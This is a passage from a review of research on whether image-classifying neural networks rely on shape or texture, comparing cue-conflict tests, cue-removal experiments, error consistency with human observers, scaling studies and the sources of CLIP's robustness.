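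The gap between networks and people depends partly on the scoring rule. When the team took a network's most probable category as its answer, however low the probability, ConvNeXt V2 kept 75% of its accuracy without local shape, almost the same share as people. The basic ResNet-50's share rose only to 36%.

### Local shape or texture?

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. This only partly contradicts the cue-conflict study, because a network can follow texture when shape and texture disagree and still recognise most ordinary photographs without texture.

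The two studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues classed a picture full of bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the bottles' contours as local shape. Burgert and colleagues would therefore call some of the earlier study's texture reliance local-shape reliance. Their results do challenge the narrower claim that networks depend mostly on surface patterns such as fur.

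Even "local shape" may be too simple a description of what the shuffle removes. Each piece keeps its contents, so a network that used only details smaller than 37 pixels should lose little, apart from any loss caused by the seams. The basic ResNet-50's large loss suggests that it also uses contours that run across several pieces. People lost only 3% when the 3-by-3 shuffle rearranged an object's larger parts, so this test gives little information about how people use global shape.

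Texture matters more when the categories are narrower. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 80% on the 16 everyday categories. Local shape was still more important than texture for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra and stone wall were among the classes for which local shape mattered unusually little.

A more serious difficulty is that shuffling may damage pictures more than filtering does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that a drop in accuracy depends both on how much a network needs a cue and on how much useful information the change destroys. Measures of edges and fine detail cannot separate the two. For example, moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the edge scores without making the object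 harder to identify.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the damage with a fixed set of handcrafted image features, independent of the networks under test. They first calculated how well these features separate the 16 categories:

separability = spread between category averages ÷ spread within categories

The damage is the proportion of this separability that a change removes:

damage = 1 − (separability of altered pictures ÷ separability of original pictures)

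Jiang and colleagues then compared blur, which reduces texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced both treatments, so the reversal does not come from the matching alone. Shuffling cuts small contours that warping leaves connected. Blur removes fine texture but also weakens edges, reducing one edge score to 57% of its original value in their measurements. A network that relied on local shape could therefore do badly under blur too. Both experiments are consistent with a network that depends on small details, but neither separates fine texture from short contours well enough to show which matters more.

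### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Removing cues also makes it possible to compare networks trained on very different kinds of pictures. This was the original aim of the project, according to BIFOLD's *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. Burgert and colleagues used five sets of everyday photographs, five of medical images (including skin lesions, blood cells and chest X-rays) and five of satellite or aerial images. Every network was a ResNet-50 with the same basic augmentation. The sets have different numbers of classes, so the team rescaled the scores:

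relative accuracy = (accuracy after removal − chance accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

On everyday photographs, networks' performance fell most when shuffling broke up local shape, and removing texture or colour had little effect. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite images performed worst when texture was removed, and they also relied on colour. Other ways of removing each cue gave similar results, apart from some differences on skin lesions and blood cells.

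These differences fit the tasks, since the colour of stained tissue helps with a diagnosis and farmland seen from above is mostly a repeating pattern. However, each network was tested on its own kind of picture, so the comparison changes the test images as well as the training images. Converting to greyscale may remove more useful information from a picture of a skin lesion than from a picture of a car, which is the same difficulty that Jiang and colleagues raised.

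A supplementary experiment better isolates the effect of training images. Burgert and colleagues compared networks trained only on satellite pictures with networks trained first on ImageNet photographs and then on satellite pictures, testing both on the same satellite pictures. The ImageNet training made networks slightly more dependent on shape, with losses up to 7% larger when shape was missing. It also made them less dependent on texture and colour, with losses up to 20% smaller when those cues were missing. For medical images, the effects varied between datasets. The satellite result is good evidence that the images a network trains on first affect which cues it uses later, although the extra training may account for some of the difference.

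### A test modelled on child studies

Three years before Burgert's study, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) tested whether background texture distorts the cue-conflict results. Its method comes from developmental psychology, where an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which other objects are also daxes. From about the age of two, children tend to choose an object of the same shape over one with the same texture, colour or size.

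A network cannot learn a new word in this way, so Tartaglini and colleagues compared how the network represented a starting object, a picture that shared its shape and a picture that shared its texture. For each picture, they recorded the list of numbers in the layer just before the network's final output. A trial counted as a shape choice if the starting object's list was closer to the shape match's list than to the texture match's. This method discards no trials, and it works on untrained networks and unfamiliar objects.

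On the original cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape on 2% of trials. The researchers then faded the background to white in steps, leaving the texture inside the object, and every network chose shape more often. With a fully white background, the ResNet-50 chose shape on slightly more than half of trials, and CLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet did so on 70% to 80%. The results were very similar when the researchers scored the label-trained networks by the original classification method, so background texture also affects the standard shape bias.

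An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly preferred shape, which was a warning sign about these results. The starting object and its shape match had identical outlines in the same position, so a network could match them by their overlapping pixels. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, every network still chose shape more often than texture, but by varying margins.

The last experiment, the closest to the test for children, combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures. Networks chose shape less often than before, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. With objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance, while the one trained on ImageNet chose shape more often. The transformer also chose shape more often after training on ImageNet. Training on ordinary photographs can therefore make a network more sensitive to shape, even if it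 favors texture on cue-conflict images.

Background texture does not fully explain the networks' preference for texture, because they still favoured it when Geirhos and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with the texture of another category. Tartaglini and colleagues reply that such a filling erases the object's inner contours and may bring in recognisable features of the other category. In their own test, a network only has to match two copies of the same outline, which is easier than recognising a cat from an outline it has never seen. A high score therefore shows that the network is sensitive to shape, but not that it can name objects by their shape.

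### REFINED-BIAS: separate pictures for shape and texture

If the cue-conflict images worked as intended, people should be able to identify both cues in them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name the shape category and the texture category of each image. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. This casts doubt on the human shape bias of about 0.96, since people may have chosen shape partly because they could not recognise the texture.

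Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which uses separate pictures for the two cues. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberry. The shape pictures show white contours on black, and the texture pictures contain rearranged patches from inside the object, with none of its outline. Each category has 300 source photographs.

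A separate group of 66 people named the new shapes correctly 99% of the time and the new textures 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement on the new pictures was 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the cue-conflict images. The new pictures are easier to recognise, but the task was also easier because each picture contained only one cue.

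The scoring also differs. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct category among all its categories, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity. A network can therefore score well on both, which a single ratio cannot show.

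With the usual 16 categories, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the correct shape on an average of 20% of the cue-conflict images. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the networks' categories, the average fell to 4%, so shape bias then describes a preference within a very small set of correct answers. The same networks averaged 46% on the new shape pictures.

Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 networks that had trained on ImageNet in different ways. In several cases the two tests disagreed:

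| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary and restyled photographs | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary and restyled photographs, then ordinary ones | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Blended, pasted and partly erased photographs | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

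Blending, pasting and erasing produced the highest shape sensitivity in the table and the lowest shape bias. The network had become better at using both shape and texture, but it still followed texture when the two conflicted. Strong adversarial training more than tripled shape bias but made the network worse at recognising outlines.

Kim and colleagues explain that shape bias can rise just because a network has lost more of its ability to use texture than to use shape. This does not explain the adversarially trained network's high shape bias, at least on these pictures, because its shape sensitivity fell further than its texture sensitivity. It may have relied on large areas of light and dark, which are present in cue-conflict images but not in thin outlines. Either way, its high shape bias does not mean it recognises shapes as people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment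 of Vision Models* (2026) still treats a higher shape bias as closer agreement with people, but warns that a model can get a high score from a few images.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues validated it by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape use raised its measure of shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. They report that Burgert's and Tartaglini's tests did not show the expected increases. This validation assumes that the training methods work as intended, which is one of the things such a test should help establish. White outlines on black are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs. A network with more varied training may recognise them better because it copes better with unusual pictures in general, without relying more on shape in ordinary ones.

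### Training effects under different measures

Training on ImageNet makes networks depend on texture by some measures but not others. The claim holds best for cue-conflict images with textured backgrounds. On REFINED-BIAS, the ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture, and removing cues gives opposite results depending on how they are removed.

The effect of restyled photographs is better established. Adding them to ordinary photographs increased both shape bias and shape sensitivity. A final round of training on ordinary photographs returned shape bias almost to its starting point, but shape sensitivity stayed well above its original level. The network had kept much of what it had learned about outlines, even though it again usually classified images by texture when shape and texture conflicted.

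Altering the same photographs more heavily during training also has a large effect on more than one test. Burgert's ResNet-50 kept much more of its accuracy after shuffling, and Kim's networks became more sensitive to shape. Measuring only shape bias would have missed this improvement. The number of training images therefore doesn't reliably indicate which cues a network uses unless the training methods are also the same.

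The evidence on web-scale training is less clear. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on two billion captioned web images, after fitting a simple ImageNet classifier to each. All three showed a shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, but only one showed a statistically significant one on cue-conflict images. CLIP was also the closest match to people in Burgert's experiment, but in the child-style test it did about as well as a transformer trained only on ImageNet. None of these comparisons changes the number of images while keeping the network design and the use of captions the same.

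The same problem affects a study of texture itself. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared one convolutional network, VGG-19, with three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT. They used photographs of textures and three kinds of synthetic texture, ranging from simple black-and-white patterns to fairly realistic pictures. Fifty-one people saw three textures at a time for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. The researchers then checked whether the kinds of texture people confused were also the ones each network represented similarly. The correlation with human performance was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the transformers, and 0.66 for VGG-19.

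De Paolis and colleagues attribute the result to the transformer design, but differences in training images could also explain it. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and DINOv2 from a collection of 142 million, although the paper describes all four networks as trained on ImageNet. The correlations are based on only six pairs of texture types, too few to establish that VGG-19 is further from people than the other networks are.

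## Comparing models trained on one million to billions of images

In a 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with human observers. The models' training sets ranged from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs to 940 million images. The models and the people classified the same 17 sets of altered pictures. Five of the sets each contain one kind of change: sketches, restyled photographs, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The other 12 cover changes such as noise, blur, rotation and low contrast, most of them at several strengths.

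The team lists 40 of the models as trained only on ImageNet. Of the other 12, eight trained on 14 million labelled images, Noisy Student on 300 million images, CLIP on 400 million, and two SWSL models on 940 million.

### Accuracy and error consistency by training-set size

The table shows a selection of the models. The averages leave out the easiest version of each distortion and any version so hard that people scored below 20%.

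| Model | Training images | Accuracy on perturbed pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.28 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, four times as wide | 1.28 million | 67.7% | 0.179 |
| ViT-S (small transformer) | 1.28 million | 57.9% | 0.216 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
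| ViT-L (large transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 400 million, with captions | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |

People who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds were slightly more accurate than CLIP and slightly less accurate than ViT-L, so the best models had caught up with them.

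The ordinary, BiT-M and SWSL versions of ResNet-50 have similar designs, so comparing them is the closest test here of the effect of dataset size alone. Accuracy was 9.5 points higher with 14 million images than with 1.28 million, but only another 2.3 points higher with 940 million. Error consistency rose from 0.208 to 0.240 and then fell to 0.211, but differences that small are hard to distinguish from noise in the measure. The three networks also had different labels and training methods, so these differences can't be attributed to dataset size alone.

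Models could also reach higher accuracy without more training images. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, trains a network without labels by having it learn to match two altered copies of the same photograph. The widest SimCLR network had the same accuracy as the SWSL ResNet-50 but was trained on less than 1/700 as many images.

Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 52 models. Training on a dataset larger than ImageNet predicted higher accuracy (p < 0.00000001) and higher error consistency (p < 0.0001). But the regression only distinguishes ImageNet from anything larger, so it treats 14 million and 940 million images as the same. It supports the claim that models trained on more images do better, but it cannot show whether the benefit continues as the training set keeps growing.

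The gain in error consistency came from five of the 17 test sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. On these, people were still more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made errors more like people's. On sketches, some models trained on large datasets, including CLIP, agreed more closely with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, error consistency did not improve with accuracy.

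The measure itself may cause some of this split. A difference in accuracy between a model and people limits the model's score, and that difference shrinks as a model catches up with people but grows as it moves ahead of them. The silhouette and edge sets also contain only 160 images each, which makes their values especially uncertain.

### Noisy Student and CLIP

Noisy Student was trained on images that an earlier network had labelled. It had the highest accuracy of the 52 models, but its error consistency was lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's and about the same as AlexNet's (0.165). CLIP, trained on a similar number of images, was 12 points less accurate than Noisy Student but had the highest error consistency of any model.

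Noisy Student and people were both right or both wrong on 76.4% of images, slightly more than the 75.8% for CLIP and people. But error consistency counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce, and chance would produce more agreement for Noisy Student because it is more accurate. The difference in accuracy between Noisy Student and people also limits the model's error consistency, but not enough to explain a score of 0.169. If people are right on about 72% of images and a model on 83%, error consistency can still reach about 0.69.

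The number of images therefore cannot explain CLIP's advantage. Geirhos and colleagues considered several other explanations, beginning with label errors. About 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and CLIP might have done better because it did not learn from such mistakes. The team had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but it was no more robust than the original. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the new labels may not have been better. The retrained network matched ImageNet's validation labels only 63.5% of the time, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The team also used the same photographs, so the experiment could not measure what captions contribute on web images.

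Learning from captions was not enough either, since a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer did poorly on almost all the perturbed sets. ViT-S and ViT-L had ordinary error consistency, so a transformer alone was also not enough. The team concluded that the combination of captions and a transformer mattered. None of these tests changed the content of CLIP's training images.

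CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of each category, so its scores also depend on how those descriptions are worded. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared one wording per category with an average over 80 wordings. With 80, accuracy on the perturbed sets rose from 55% to 71%, while shape bias fell from 0.80 to 0.57. The network and its training images were the same both times, so a shape-bias figure for CLIP is weak evidence about the effect of its training images unless the wording is also reported.

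Some differences between models come from augmentation rather than the training method. SimCLR networks did unusually well on noise, low contrast and pictures reduced to fine detail, but Geirhos and colleagues found that they had no advantage over label-trained networks that had received the same augmentation.

Fine-tuning on augmented pictures can also raise a model's shape bias while making its errors less consistent with people's. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports this for a ResNet. A transformer's shape bias also rose, but the consistency of its errors with people's did not change significantly.

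The strongest evidence that the content of training images matters comes from comparing models. Geirhos and colleagues predicted that two networks with different architectures trained on the same images would make more similar errors than two networks with the same architecture trained on different images. They compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

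| Test images | ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Restyled photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Both training sets contain the same number of images of the same objects, so restyling alone changed which pictures the network got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts from them, whatever their design. The low figure for restyled photographs is less surprising than the others, because one of the two networks had trained on such photographs.

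### A transformer trained on four billion images

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger model on many more images. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the network's weights. The training set was an extended version of Google's JFT collection, with about 4 billion images and 30,000 semi-automatic labels. Training went through the set about three times, showing the model roughly 11.5 billion images, counting repeats.

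The team then fine-tuned three copies on ImageNet, using pictures 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. All three had a higher shape bias than any earlier model in the comparison. The 384-pixel copy reached 0.87, compared with 0.96 for people. On the 17 perturbed sets, the copies differed considerably:

| Picture width | Accuracy on perturbed pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 83.7% | 0.197 |
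| 384 pixels | 79.8% | 0.258 |
| 560 pixels | 63.9% | 0.281 |

The most accurate of the three copies made the least human-like errors, and the copy that matched CLIP's error consistency was 20 points less accurate. All three were trained on the same 4 billion images, so neither the number of images nor their content can explain the differences. Changing the resolution shifted error consistency by 0.084, slightly more than the difference between an ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP.

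One possible reason is that the standard test pictures are only 224 pixels wide. Enlarging them adds no detail, so each of the transformer's small patches covers a smoother piece of the picture. This could make fine texture less useful, although Djolonga and colleagues did not test this.

The high shape bias could come from the larger model, the larger training set or both. On some other tests, the team compared the model with a smaller transformer, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same images. With a simple classifier fitted to each, both models recognised about 94.3% of renditions, which are drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of objects. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the larger model scored 74.3% and the smaller one 71.5%. Making the model more than five times larger helped with difficult photographs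 but not with renditions, where there was less room to improve.

The model also did badly at predicting how similar people find a picture and a distorted copy of it. Djolonga and colleagues adapted the model to pictures 64 pixels wide, and it classified them more accurately than any network trained directly on ImageNet. But its perceptual-similarity score was 64.9, the lowest of the trained models they compared and not far above the 62.3 that the same network scored before any training. Training on billions of labelled images had nonetheless brought the model closer to people in choosing shape over texture.

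### Image generators used as classifiers

Programs that generate pictures from written descriptions also learn from very large sets of captioned images. Jaini and colleagues turned three of them into classifiers: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it and then asks the model to restore it once for each category, with a description such as "a bad photo of a dog". The best restoration decides the answer:

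answer = the category with the smallest average of weight × (difference between original and restoration)²

The average covers many amounts of noise and gives more weight to smaller amounts. Parti instead builds a picture piece by piece, so it can directly calculate how probable the test picture is under each description.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on perturbed pictures | Error consistency with people |
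|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.99 | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 58% | 0.23 |
| 22-billion-parameter transformer, 384 pixels | 0.87 | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise | 0.57 | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 trained and tested with diffusion noise | 0.78 | 43% | 0.18 |

All three generators had a shape bias within the range for individual people, 0.92 to 0.99. Imagen also had the highest error consistency of any model then tested, but its lead over CLIP was only about 0.03, and people still agreed much more with one another. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects and also had trouble producing pictures of them on request.

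The generators were trained on fewer images than the 22-billion-parameter transformer, so more data does not explain their higher shape bias. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the cause was the noise used in training, which hides fine texture before it hides large shapes. They tested this by adding the same kind of noise to ImageNet photographs while training a ResNet-50. Shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57, and to 0.78 when the test pictures were noisy as well.

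As in Hermann's experiments, shape bias rose without any additional photographs. But the network with a shape bias of 0.78 was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were less like people's. It also trained for 300 passes through ImageNet instead of the usual 90, which may have contributed to the change.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since Parti has a shape bias of 0.92 and does not learn by removing noise. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the generators also differ from the other models in size, image resolution, training images and how they process language. For example, Imagen received pictures shrunk to only 64 pixels wide, which removes much of their texture.

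### Similarity judgements

A model could classify images well but group objects differently from the way people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1.46 million judgements from 5,301 online workers. For each judgement, a worker saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. A model's odd one out was the picture that remained after the two with the most similar internal representations were paired.

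Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and even a perfect model could match only about 67%, because people disagree on many of these trials. Across the models, agreement with people barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy (0.099). Using a larger network or a different design also made almost no difference.

Training images and training objectives, the rules for scoring a network's output during training, had much larger effects. Models trained on larger and more varied sets of images than ImageNet agreed better with people, as did models that learned from captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues nevertheless judged that scaling alone was unlikely to produce human-like representations. When they used some of the human judgements to reweight a network's existing representation, its agreement with people improved on new objects and on two other sets of judgements. The network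 already contained much of the necessary information but weighted it differently than people do.

Later work, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), went further by fine-tuning whole models towards human judgements. The original models agreed poorly with people on almost every set of judgements. After fine-tuning, they agreed with people about equally well, whatever their design, original training images or objective. Suitable fine-tuning can therefore largely remove the differences left by the original training images, at least for judgements of this kind.

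### Scaling laws for behaviour and the brain

Most of these comparisons use already trained models that differ in many ways at once. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) instead trained more than 600 networks themselves. They used all of ImageNet, all of EcoSet (1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories), and random subsets of each with one to 300 images per category. As with the JFT subsets, this varied the number of images but not the mix.

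They compared each network with primates in two ways. The behavioural test measured how closely the network's confusions between categories matched those of primate observers on 240 images. The brain tests measured how well the network's internal responses predicted recordings from four visual areas of the primate brain. A score of 1 is the highest that the noise in the data allows. Gokce and Schrimpf then fitted a curve to each kind of score, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

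behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

On this curve, the brain score levels off at 0.48, about half of the maximum, regardless of further training. The behavioural score approaches 1, but extremely slowly. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining distance to 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested, which were far below web scale.

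More training data helped more than larger networks did. For the best average score on the brain and behavioural tests, the estimate is that data should grow as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, that means about five times as much data and a network twice as large. Data here is the total number of images shown during training, counting repeats. Most of the networks went through their training set 100 times, so a set with ten times as many images also meant ten times as many images shown, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

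The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet fell close to the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below those curves, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the scores.

These results seem to conflict with Muttenthaler's, because Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score rose closely with classification accuracy, while Muttenthaler's odd-one-out agreement did not. But the studies used different tasks and different ranges of models. Some of Gokce and Schrimpf's networks were trained on only one photograph per category and could barely classify anything, which left much more room for accuracy and human-like confusions to improve together. Neither study tested models on deliberately distorted pictures, so neither shows how error consistency on such pictures would change with scale.

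### Longer training on the same images

A model may change which cues it uses as it trains for longer, even on the same images. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one OpenCLIP transformer using copies saved from before training began up to epoch 65. An epoch normally means one pass through the training set. If that holds here, the later copies had seen the same images more often rather than a larger set of images.

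The team tested each copy on small photographs from 100 categories, with and without Gaussian noise, and on the cue-conflict images. For each cue-conflict image, the model had to choose between a description of the shape category and one of the texture category. Texture bias and the share of accuracy lost to noise both peaked early in training and then fell, while accuracy on clean photographs kept rising.

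On one measure, however, agreement with people declined. The model's comparisons between clean and distorted pictures matched human ratings of image quality fairly well early in training, but less well later. The 22-billion-parameter transformer showed the same mismatch between measures, with a high shape bias but a poor perceptual-similarity score.

Longer training can therefore reduce texture bias and sensitivity to noise without new kinds of images. Part of the apparent benefit of web-scale training may come from showing models images billions of times, so a fair test of dataset size would hold constant the total number of times images are shown. However, the study has only one model. Its texture bias and noise sensitivity had a correlation of 0.62 over training, but this does not show that a shift towards shape made the model resistant to noise, because two measures that both change steadily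 during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

### Grading distortions by human difficulty

The 2021 comparison averages error consistency over mild and severe distortions. In 2026, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed its human data to find out whether the ranking of models depends on how hard the pictures are for people. They used 14 of the 17 sets and tested 31 models. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common scale, so they graded every distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy:

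difficulty score = (average on distorted pictures − average on clean pictures) ÷ standard deviation on clean pictures

Before averaging, Xu and colleagues converted each accuracy a to ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. A more negative score means a harder distortion. The scores fell into four groups: clean or nearly clean, moderate, severe and unrecognisable. People were only guessing in the last group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with models.

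They averaged two measures of agreement between people and models. One was error consistency, and the other was how often a person and a model gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, corrected for chance. They then divided the average by the agreement between people on the same pictures, because a model can hardly be expected to match people where people disagree.

| Difficulty for people | Order of the model families, most human-like first |
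|---|---|
| Moderate | Models trained with captions and convolutional networks, then transformers |
| Severe | Models trained with captions and transformers, then convolutional networks |

In the reanalysis, CLIP and related models remain at or near the top, but the order below them changes. In the 2021 regression, transformers' errors were more human-like overall than those of convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues found that this holds only for severe distortions and reverses for moderate ones. Under severe blur and noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

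Nearly all the convolutional networks and most of the transformers had trained only on ImageNet, so the reversal probably reflects their designs more than their training images. Xu and colleagues blurred the comparison slightly by grouping EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on more images, with the transformers. The caption-trained models had trained with captions and on far more images, up to about 2 billion, so their lead cannot be credited to either one alone. Even these models fell well short of the agreement between people on both moderate and severe distortions.

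## Training CLIP without drawings and paintings

CLIP names sketches and paintings much more accurately than networks trained on ImageNet do. Its training differed from theirs in several ways, any of which could explain its advantage. From 2022 on, several groups retrained CLIP on image collections they had built, so that they could change one factor at a time. They measured only accuracy, so their results do not explain why CLIP's errors agree with people's more than other models' errors do.

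### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual pictures too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. A shifted test shows the same kinds of object as ImageNet, but in a different kind of picture.

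The shifted tests in these studies contain pictures that people drew or photographed, unlike ImageNet-C, whose distortions come from a computer program. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs that researchers collected in the same way as the originals, and ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

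To get the prediction, researchers test many ImageNet-trained networks on both ImageNet and the shifted test. When they convert each accuracy a to ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), the networks fall close to a straight line:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = w × ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) + b

Here a is a network's ImageNet accuracy, s is its predicted accuracy on the shifted test, and w and b are the slope and height of the fitted line. Then:

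effective robustness = actual accuracy on the shifted test − s

For example, a network that scores 68% on ImageNet should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. A CLIP model with that ImageNet score reached 44.8% on the sketches, so its effective robustness was about 31 points.

A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. A model that guesses at random does equally badly on every test, so its accuracy doesn't drop when the pictures change. The 2020 paper therefore recommends checking that a change in training also raises accuracy on the shifted test.

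### Testing five explanations

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the wording of the category descriptions at test time, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a network for matching pairs that belong together.

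They ruled out the number of images as the explanation based on earlier experiments. Networks trained on random subsets of one collection are less accurate on both ImageNet and the shifted tests, but the two accuracies still fall on the same line when plotted against each other.

To test the effect of captions, the team needed pictures with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained CLIP on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. On most of the shifted tests, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below the original CLIP. Starting with the original CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

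However, these models were weak. The best CLIP model trained on full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches, so a benefit from captions would be hard to detect.

A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, which served as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions. The network's labels still came from captions, but it never learned from full sentences.

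Over a hundred variations in the category descriptions raised effective robustness only when they lowered accuracy, and the gain was about what mixing in random guesses would produce. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet photographs also showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the remaining factor, the source of the images, accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. They think captions help indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a varied training set without labelling it.

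### Mixing image sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP models trained separately on images from six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two general web collections, Conceptual Captions and LAION. LAION is an open collection of captioned images from web pages. The version discussed below has about 400 million images.

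No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Shutterstock and the two general collections did much better on renditions than the other three sources. All six sources produced the same line on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's.

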